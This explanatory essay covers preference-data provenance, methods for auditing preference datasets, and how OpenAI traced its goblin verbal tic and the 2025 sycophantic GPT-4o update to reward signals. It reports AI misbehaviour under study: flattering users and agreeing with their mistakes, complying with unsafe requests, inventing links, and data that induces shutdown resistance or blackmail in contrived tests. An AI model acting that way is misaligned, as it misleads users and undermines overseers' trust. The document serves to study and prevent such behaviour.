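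Preference datasets often combine several votes on the same pair of answers into one label. For HelpSteer2-Preference, each labeller scored a pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues then took the three votes closest to each other and rounded their average. Suppose five people vote −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, so the pair enters training as "the second answer is better". The final label doesn't record that two of the five people thought the first answer was much better.

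Wang and colleagues also dropped a tenth of the pairs because even the three closest votes were too far apart, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa, the measure of agreement, rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.878. They take this as a sign of reliable data, but much of the rise comes from removing the votes that disagree. Removing those votes is a sensible way to reduce noise when a question has a right answer, but on rent control they may have been the most informative part of the data.

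Loading the data for training discards more information. NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has more than 40,000 samples. The loading function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* turns each sample into a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and drops the strength of the preference, as is usual. If the preference is zero, the function uses the first answer as both the chosen and the rejected answer, and logs an occasional warning. Such a pair has no effect on DPO training, because the two identical answers cancel out. The discarded details are still in the original dataset, but someone who receives only the prepared file does not have them.

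Merging datasets causes the same kind of loss, because only the fields that every dataset shares are available for the whole mixture. HH-RLHF has no preference strengths or labeller IDs, so a developer who combines it with PRISM in one simple format has to drop those fields from PRISM or leave them blank for every HH-RLHF pair.

Relabelling can even change who made the judgement while the dataset keeps its name. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and answers and had GPT-4o choose new winners based on which answer better expressed particular values, such as traditional ones. On 120 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% for traditional against secular values and 78% for survival against self-expression. Zhang and colleagues disclose this, but if a later developer copied the relabelled pairs and recorded their source only as "PRISM", an auditor would mistake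 the AI-generated labels for the choices of 1,500 people.

In the last step, a developer may reuse the winning answers alone to fine-tune a later model, as Zhang's team did in some experiments. The winning answers then serve as demonstrations, with no record of which answers they beat or by how much. An auditor looking for the cause of a behaviour learned from these demonstrations won't find it in the new model's preference data.

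### How often the instructions change

Instructions can change several times while a dataset is being built. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI revised its InstructGPT guidelines throughout the project, and the paper links to the final version.

Apple revised its guide for rating a digital assistant twice in about four months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to 23 September 2024, version 3.2 to 11 November and version 3.3 to 27 January 2025. The site reported no huge changes between the three versions. The disputed edits on sensitive topics followed in March 2025.

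Transperfect, Apple's contractor, reported a much faster pace. 9to5Mac quotes its co-chief executive as saying that the company received more than 70 updates to its guidelines in a year, or about one every five days, though the figure may cover several guides. At that rate, there would be about eight updates during a six-week labelling contract.

Apple's version numbers, by contrast, rose twice in 126 days, or about six times a year. So most of the 70 updates either concerned other documents or left the number unchanged. If the text changed but the number didn't, a record containing only "version 3.2" wouldn't identify the text the labeller had read, and a copy of the text would be safer. Search Engine Land gives the leaked document's title as "Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor", so the number was on the guide. It isn't public whether Apple's software also attaches the number to each label.

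Suppose a company tells labellers to prioritise helpfulness and later tells them to prioritise safety. Under each instruction, 100 people compare the crash diet with the slower weight-loss plan, and 90 follow the instruction.

| Labels | Crash diet wins | Slower plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: helpfulness first | 90 | 10 |
| Version 2: safety first | 10 | 90 |
| Both versions, without the version field | 100 | 100 |

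With the version field, the developer can see that the labels reflect two clear, opposite policies, and can drop or reverse the older labels. Without it, each label records only which answer the labeller preferred, so choices made under version 1 can't be distinguished from those made under version 2. The totals would also look the same if 200 people had followed one vague instruction and disagreed. A reward model trained on these labels would give the two answers the same score, although labellers weren't asked to treat them as equal under either version.

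A less even mixture is harder to spot. If the company has three times as many labels from version 1 as from version 2, the crash diet wins 70% of the time. An auditor could read that as noise or as a real division of opinion, even though nine in ten labellers followed the rule they were given.

Dates can partly replace the missing field. A developer with a dated archive of the guide can use each label's date to work out which version the labeller used, provided nobody was still working from an old copy.

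### What AI judges make easier to log

A developer can keep detailed records of an AI judge's labelling without invading anyone's privacy. The instructions are part of the judge's input, so the developer can save their exact text with every label. The developer can also log the judge's version and settings, the order of the answers and the probability the judge gave to each. In Anthropic's constitutional method, the log could also include the principle drawn for that comparison.

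Zhang and colleagues print the judge's full prompt, including its definitions of the values. They also explain that the judge saw every pair in both orders and that they counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. A reader who thinks the definition of "traditional values" is slanted can point to its exact wording. Had human labellers worked from the same definition, no log would have captured how each of them understood it.

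Logs don't always identify the exact version of a model. PRISM lists some models by dated versions, such as "gpt-4-1106-preview", and others by general names, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", which OpenAI has used for a series of models. If a log gives only a general name for an AI judge, or the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can run the same comparison again. An AI judge's written explanation is also no firmer evidence of what caused its choice than a person's explanation would be.

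### What records cost

Several of the most useful fields take little effort to record. Software can store the instruction text, the question, the order of the answers and the models that produced them without asking the labeller for anything, and these fields reveal little about the labeller.

Recording the strength of a preference takes slightly more effort, but it can improve the reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2-Preference by changing the usual penalty for each pair to

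−m · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference then counts three times as much as a slight one. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, this raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7.

Written reasons had no such benefit. The team also trained models to write a comparison before giving a verdict, using the labellers' reasons as examples. These models scored 88.1, while a version trained only on the verdicts scored 90.0. There may be better ways to use reasons in training, but on these results a company that cares mainly about benchmarks has little motive to pay for written reasons. They are mostly useful to someone who later wants to know why a labeller preferred an answer.

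Even when labellers' reasons are recorded, they can mislead. PRISM's labellers rated how much various qualities had mattered to their choice of model. Helpfulness and good writing both averaged 82.5 out of 100, and reflecting the labeller's own values averaged 66.9. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and Kirk and colleagues found that for most qualities the ratings closely tracked those for how well the answer had performed. The labellers may have been describing an answer they liked more than explaining their decision. Recorded times can also mislead. The average PRISM conversation took 9 minutes, but the longest took nearly five hours because some people left and came back.

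The most serious drawback of recording details about labellers is the risk to their privacy. PRISM links a person's religion, ethnicity and description of their own values to what they said about subjects such as abortion. The dataset leaves out names, and Kirk and colleagues found no personal details in the 167 human-written texts that their software had flagged as possibly containing them. But the 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, so some countries have only a few participants, and an acquaintance might recognise someone from the combination of their age, country and opinions.

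Community Alignment promised its labellers that the data "cannot be traced back to any individual". But it also groups each person's labels, and the median labeller made 67 comparisons, many on prompts they had written about work, family or religion. A longer record is more useful for studying a person's preferences, but it also makes that person easier to recognise.

A company can avoid much of this risk in its own archive. The vendor could keep the list of names and give the laboratory a pseudonym for each labeller that is valid for one project, with no demographic details. That would be enough to find out whether ten people produced most of a lean in the labels, but not whether those ten had the same politics, which an auditor of the rent control labels might want to know. Publishing the data calls for more caution than keeping it, because a company can't take back what it has published.

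### What the law requires

Disclosure law deals with whole datasets. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office that groups content by type of source, such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. The office can also request technical documentation, which must describe where the data came from and how the provider curated it but need not include the labels themselves.

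California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It comes slightly closer to covering preference data, because developers must describe the types of labels in any labelled dataset. The description "comparisons between two answers" would probably satisfy this requirement. Developers don't have to disclose who made the labels or under which instructions.

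Apple (2026) published such a summary on 1 January 2026, the day the Californian duty began. It lists public information, data licensed or purchased from third parties, open-source data, data from user studies, and synthetic data. Labels from a contractor such as Transperfect could count as purchased data, or the summary could omit them if Apple uses them only for evaluation, as it says it does. A company can therefore comply with both laws without disclosing any labels or keeping a record of how they were made.

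### Unpublished and lost

Developers may still have much of the information that outsiders can't see. Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families against ten questions, including how the developers chose labellers and filtered their data. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper answers most of them. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found no further information on who the labellers were or where the prompts came from, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI kept those records. For InstructGPT, the company must have had labeller IDs at some point, because it reported separate results for labellers who had contributed to the training data and those who hadn't.

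OpenAI reports that it dropped ties from training for InstructGPT, and Anthropic reports that it left the weakest preferences in its early data out of training and weighted the rest equally. Neither company reports in its paper that it deleted the original labels, so both sets could still be in an archive.

Some information was never collected. NVIDIA's labellers could not mark a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for small differences. They could reject both answers as invalid, but if two good answers seemed equal, they had to pick one. Unless a labeller mentioned this in the written reason, nobody can tell, even from complete records, which of those choices were real preferences.

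## Checking a preference dataset before training

To find out what the labels reward as a whole, an auditor has to look for patterns across thousands of pairs, preferably before anyone trains a model on them. Even complete records of who made each label, and under which rules, don't show this.

Reading a sample is an unreliable check, though a natural first one. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning researchers on sets of about 150 demonstrations that changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, for example by making it act distressed. The researchers had to pick, from a list of eight, a behaviour that the data induced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets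 happened to induce. These figures may not carry over to preference pairs, because the demonstration sets were artificial and many were designed to be hard to predict. But the effects of preference pairs are probably no easier to predict by reading, because what a pair teaches depends on the difference between its two answers.

Statistical methods can cover every pair. They differ mainly in how much the auditor has to guess before starting.

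### Features chosen in advance

The simplest method starts from a list of suspects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether human preference labels encourage sycophancy, in which a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and chose 24 features, including "truthful", "polite" and agreement with beliefs the user had stated. GPT-4 then recorded which answer in each pair had more of each feature. The researchers fitted the formula

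P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄)

where each φ is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the number of points the feature is worth. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into separate contributions.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although truthfulness also helped an answer win. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24, but at β = 0.1 the formula for the best possible policy would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

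A feature missing from the list can distort the result, as in the later regression by Revel and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by removing one feature at a time and refitting the formula. Agreement still ranked near the top, though assertiveness sometimes ranked higher. The test covers only features that someone had thought of, so it would miss an unexpected one such as the word "lantern".

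*Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides an open toolkit for measuring which personality traits a preference dataset encourages, so auditors no longer have to build their own.

### Principles recovered from the labels

Constitutional AI turns written principles into labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, searching for a short list of principles that would lead a model to reproduce existing labels.

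A language model first takes one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and generates principles that could explain the choice. If answer A won on a question about rent control, the model might generate "prefer the answer that gives both sides" and "prefer the answer with bullet points". Software groups similar principles from all the pairs and keeps one from each group. The model then checks whether each remaining principle favours the first answer, the second or neither in each pair. The researchers drop principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, and rank the others by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

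When the team created labels from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, the method often recovered similar rules. A harder test used human labels from a dataset called AlpacaEval, with every label reversed. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs when given principles recovered from 65 pairs, and 27% without them. The reversal mattered because a model that shares the labellers' tastes can reproduce their ordinary choices without any principles.

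The result also depends on which model applies the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list, so an auditor who used that model might have rejected good principles.

Findeis and colleagues then searched several sets of human labels for possible biases. A principle favouring numbered lists matched the human choice in 62% of the pairs where it applied on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 72% on PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched the human choice 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena.

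An auditor can compare the principles recovered from the labels with the labeller instructions. A principle that is missing from the instructions may point to an unintended feature. If a rule in the instructions matches none of the recovered principles, labellers may have ignored it, or the candidate answers may have given them no chance to apply it.

But several lists may fit the same labels equally well. Findeis's team warns that someone could pick the list that best supports a prejudice, especially when explaining a demographic group's preferences.

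### Features learned from the answers

Movva and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require anyone to propose a reason for each choice. It has three steps.

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few recurring patterns. By default they use 32 patterns per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A pattern's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if B does.

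The patterns have no names at this stage. In the second step, GPT-5 writes a description of each pattern, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the pattern is strong. A smaller model, given only the description, then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the description if these judgements correlate reliably with the pattern's values.

Neither step uses the labels, so a developer can find a dataset's measurable preferences (the differences between answers that labellers could reward) before paying anyone to label it. If no pair contains one answer that takes a side and one that doesn't, the developer can still add such pairs cheaply.

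The third step finds the expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer won. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The number b then measures the feature's effect with length held constant, c measures the effect of length, and a is a constant. The team reports b as a change in win rate.

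Auditors comparing datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment need to separate what labellers preferred from what the candidate answers let them choose between, because the answers varied in different ways in each dataset. An auditor who looked only at the expressed preferences might think that PRISM's labellers cared more about whether an answer engaged with the topic, when Community Alignment's labellers rarely had a choice between answers that did and answers that didn't.

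On average across the datasets, the features recovered 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. So most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF isn't on the list of features but can still affect training. The length of the list also depends partly on the number of patterns chosen. On Community Alignment, 32 patterns yielded 24 distinct features and 128 yielded 72.

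The team checked its features against the reasons labellers wrote in Community Alignment, which the method does not use. The labeller's reason matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The team also compared its top ten features on each of five datasets with ten principles from inverse constitutional AI. Of the team's 50 features, 43 reliably predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse constitutional AI also missed the strongest preference on LMArena, a preference against refusals. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity".

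LMArena and HH-RLHF show opposite preferences on jokes as well as refusals. Jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF.

Movva's team used the refusal feature to repair the LMArena data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. In most of these pairs, voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A small reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After training on the repaired data, the score was 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The repaired model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and the team didn't train a chatbot with it. Reversing the labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, and the dataset's records should show this.

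### Choosing what a model may learn

An audit is more useful if it predicts what training will do. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit of Dolci, an open preference dataset used for the OLMo models, could do this. Their results concern preference labels of unstated origin. They also used sparse autoencoders, but applied them to the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B instead of to text embeddings.

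Their audit has two views. The first starts from a concept in the answers, such as religious doctrine, and finds the groups of pairs in which winning answers have more of it than losing ones. The researchers subtract the average difference in the rest of the dataset, because winning answers may contain more of almost everything if they are longer. The second view starts from a type of prompt and looks for what the winning answers have in common. It can show, for example, whether the labels favour refusals only for dangerous requests or for harmless ones too.

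Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and measured how its answers changed. Predictions from the first view explained about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9), and predictions from the second explained 58%. Many prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. They measured these changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate on other prompts.

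The first view showed pairs in which the winning answer complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model did refuse harmful requests less often, and so did three other models trained on the same data. The second view showed answers that flattered users who had speculative ideas about physics, and answers on sensitive subjects that were full of links, nearly all of them made up.

Once developers know about such a concept, they can try to stop the model from learning it. The study compares four ways of doing so:

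| Method | What the developer does during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs, or parts of answers, in which the concept explains the choice |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts points for the concept from the reward |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that asks for the concept, then removes it after training |
| Activation steering | Pushes the model's internal activations towards the concept, then stops after training |

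The last two methods work because the prompt or the push already accounts for the concept, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly the answer shows the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose answer A on rent control scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, and the developer wants to remove a preference for bullet points. If s is 1 for A and 0 for B, and λ is 0.5, then A's score falls to 0.7. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, and the predicted chance that A wins falls from 69% to 57%.

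Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Filtering out individual tokens also worked well for formatting such as bold text and tables. But most methods affected more than their target. For example, a correction aimed at bold text could also reduce tables and emojis. The underlying theory assumes concepts are independent, but formatting habits tend to occur together.

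The corrections worked less well on behaviours tied to particular prompts. The team tried to reduce four of these, including flattery about physics, but only made-up links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Fan fiction with questionable content, another of the four, still increased during DPO after the researchers had filtered out the matching pairs. They found many more such stories in the SFT demonstrations, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had learned from them. An auditor who checked only the preference labels would have missed the stories in the demonstrations.

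### What these audits can miss

All these audits find correlations between the features of answers and labellers' choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The pairs suggest that these answers often lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand.

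A correlation can be enough to predict a problem because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause anyone's choice. A reward model trained on these labels might mark down answers that mention sustainability even where it is relevant, such as in a question about cutting a factory's emissions. The correlation doesn't show that labellers dislike environmental advice, though.

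Checking each inference with labellers as they work is one way to get closer to the reasons for their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), software showed people what it had inferred from each choice and let them confirm, remove or change it. These corrections improved predictions of later choices in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. The method may be harder to apply to chatbot answers, because the software's list of possible reasons captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

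Some qualities are hard for an audit to detect. Movva's team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. This method could therefore miss a bias towards confident wrong answers.

A reader may also see no sign of a trait in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs can pass on a trait such as sycophancy without stating it, and presents a method that can recover a description of the trait. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, found a similar problem in demonstration data. Neither searching for keywords nor having GPT-4o read the examples predicted that training would make a model favour pandas or Ronald Reagan.

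Their alternative averages the model's internal activations over the training examples and adds that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. For Reagan, it predicted a rise from 9% to 22% of answers, but training raised the figure to 98%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the figure fell to 3%. The method can warn of changes that reading the examples misses, but it can get the size or even the direction of a change wrong.

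### Separating the instruction from the labeller

None of these audits shows whether a preference came from the instructions or from the labellers who applied them, and neither do methods that start from a trained model's behaviour. For example, if even-handed answers on politics win 70% of the time, labellers may be following a rule or may just like such answers.

Good records can offer clues about where a preference came from. Using the labeller IDs in the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its labellers prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists. Such a difference between labellers with the same instructions probably reflects their own preferences. If the records include instruction versions, an auditor can also compare labels from before and after a rule changed, but the prompts or the model that wrote the answers may have changed at the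 same time.

An experiment could separate the two more cleanly. The auditor would recruit new labellers, half through the company's usual screening and half without it. Within each group, a random half would get the full guide, and the rest would get the same guide without the rule on political neutrality. All four groups would label the same pairs. The labellers have to be new because people who have worked under the rule may keep following it after the auditor removes it.

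The table shows some possible results, with invented figures for how often the even-handed answer wins.

| Screened, with rule | Screened, no rule | Unscreened, with rule | Unscreened, no rule | Likely source of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 69% | 51% | The rule |
| 70% | 68% | 54% | 52% | Screening for people who already prefer such answers |
| 70% | 53% | 54% | 52% | The rule, but only among screened labellers |
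| 70% | 69% | 70% | 68% | A taste both groups share, or another feature of the answers |

With 400 independent labels in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 3.4 percentage points. The experiment could then easily detect an 18-point effect, but not a 3-point one. Labels from the same person aren't independent, so it would be better to have many labellers judge a few pairs each than to have a few labellers judge many. If the results matched the last row, the auditor could rewrite the answers to match in length and format and run the comparison again.

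An auditor could run a cheap pilot with AI judges. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) ran a similar comparison on annotation tasks, though not on preference pairs, and found that giving models the written guidelines substantially improved their performance on every dataset. To compare the pilot with human labels, the auditor could use the scheme of Buyl and colleagues, who record each choice by a person, reward model or language model as 1, −1, or 0 for indifference. A pilot could show that a rule's wording has no effect on an AI judge, but people may still read the rule differently.

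## Tracing a behaviour to a reward signal

Audits of preference data predict habits from the labels, but after a release, investigators usually have to work backwards from a habit that users have noticed to its cause. Developers often train on several reward signals, so an easy first step is to check which of them gave higher scores to answers with the habit. This requires no retraining and no access to individual labels.

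Suppose the total reward R is a weighted sum of signals, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ and so on. An investigator takes answers to the same prompts, with and without the habit, and compares their average scores:

gap in R = w₁ × (gap in r₁) + w₂ × (gap in r₂) + …

Each term is one signal's contribution. A signal with a large gap may still matter little if its weight is small.

OpenAI has published accounts of two investigations that ended at a reward signal. One concerned goblins and the other flattery.

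### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was especially alarmed at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying frequencies, so both words may still have been rare.

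Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they clustered. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

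This pointed to the Nerdy personality, but not yet to a reward. Nerdy worked through a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins sometimes without any special training.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

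If the signal did not favour creatures, roughly half the datasets should show a higher score for them. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing a higher score. Chance alone would produce at least 16 out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. But OpenAI reports neither the size of the score differences nor the weight of the signal, so outsiders can't work out how strongly it affected the model's behaviour.

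The comparison also can't separate the effect of creatures from the effect of playfulness. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but a reward for playfulness alone could produce the same scores, much as a preference for warmth produced a lean towards "lantern" in the invented example. Replacing each goblin with a duller image and scoring the answers again would help to separate the two effects.

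Finally, OpenAI tested whether the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt by tracking mentions during training with and without it. OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions (to use invented figures, from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it). OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. However, something else in the training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI doesn't report a run without the Nerdy reward, which would be the direct test.

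### How the habit got into later models

OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes more likely to produce the tic.

By then the habit is part of the starting probabilities π₀, so the new model's rewards may show nothing wrong.

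OpenAI gives this explanation for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause. A search of its SFT data turned up many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had meanwhile retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It also added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

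Finding goblins in the data doesn't prove that they caused the habit. There is better evidence from other traits that demonstrations written by a model can pass on its habits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied only the source of the answers. The new model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when they came from OLMo's SFT data, which other models had written. A tendency to blackmail in a contrived test followed the same pattern, but a third trait, showing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on the source of the answers.

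For about 7% of the prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to just these prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts about the year, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The remaining examples apparently also contained the habit in a weaker form. A filter for creature words could have the same problem.

In an earlier update, Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, not from reinforcement learning, so rewards may be the wrong place to start when tracing a behaviour. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families.

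### What the goblin account leaves open

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward, and the report mentions no labellers. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on human preference labels, an AI judge given a description of the personality, or something else. If it came from an AI judge, perhaps no person ever preferred an answer for mentioning a goblin.

A rubric for an AI judge can reward things its designers didn't ask for. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

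Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, once with each rubric and once with a rubric for the opposite value. They measured how often the models agreed with a user when they should have objected. After 1,000 steps the averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, and the gap had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked values that were likely to show an effect, and for 20 randomly chosen values the gaps went in both directions. The results are evidence that AI-generated rewards can cause this habit, but they don't measure how often this happens.

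It's also unclear why the reward favoured creatures, or where the first creatures came from. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Outsiders can study how the habit spreads, but they have to introduce it themselves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a dataset made by giving a small Qwen model the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. These demonstrations imitate the later part of OpenAI's loop but leave out the reward.

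### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

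In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was the additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

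A reward signal can lose influence without changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a candid one, while the user-rating signal scores it 0.6 points above.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Total advantage of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.10 |

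In the second row, users' taste for flattery is already part of the reward, but training still discourages flattery. With slightly more weight on the ratings, training encourages it. If two other changes had each slightly weakened the primary signal, a test of any one change alone might have shown no problem.

OpenAI is cautious about the cause. It calls its view an "early assessment", says each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison of scores like the one for goblins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked with newspaper colleagues to interview more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, are more definite about the cause. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

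Two details complicate even this account. OpenAI's first explanation presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in the second the company calls the signal an addition. It may have used ratings before in some other form, but then it isn't clear what changed. The March version it restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Unless the March version was trained on the same signal, the new signal can explain only the extra flattery in April.

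Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Each model's training was the same with and without the profile, so searching the reward signals would not reveal this effect.

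### Why the tests didn't catch it

OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not it has improved.

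People can also like an assistant that is bad for them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Validating advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they still trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them.

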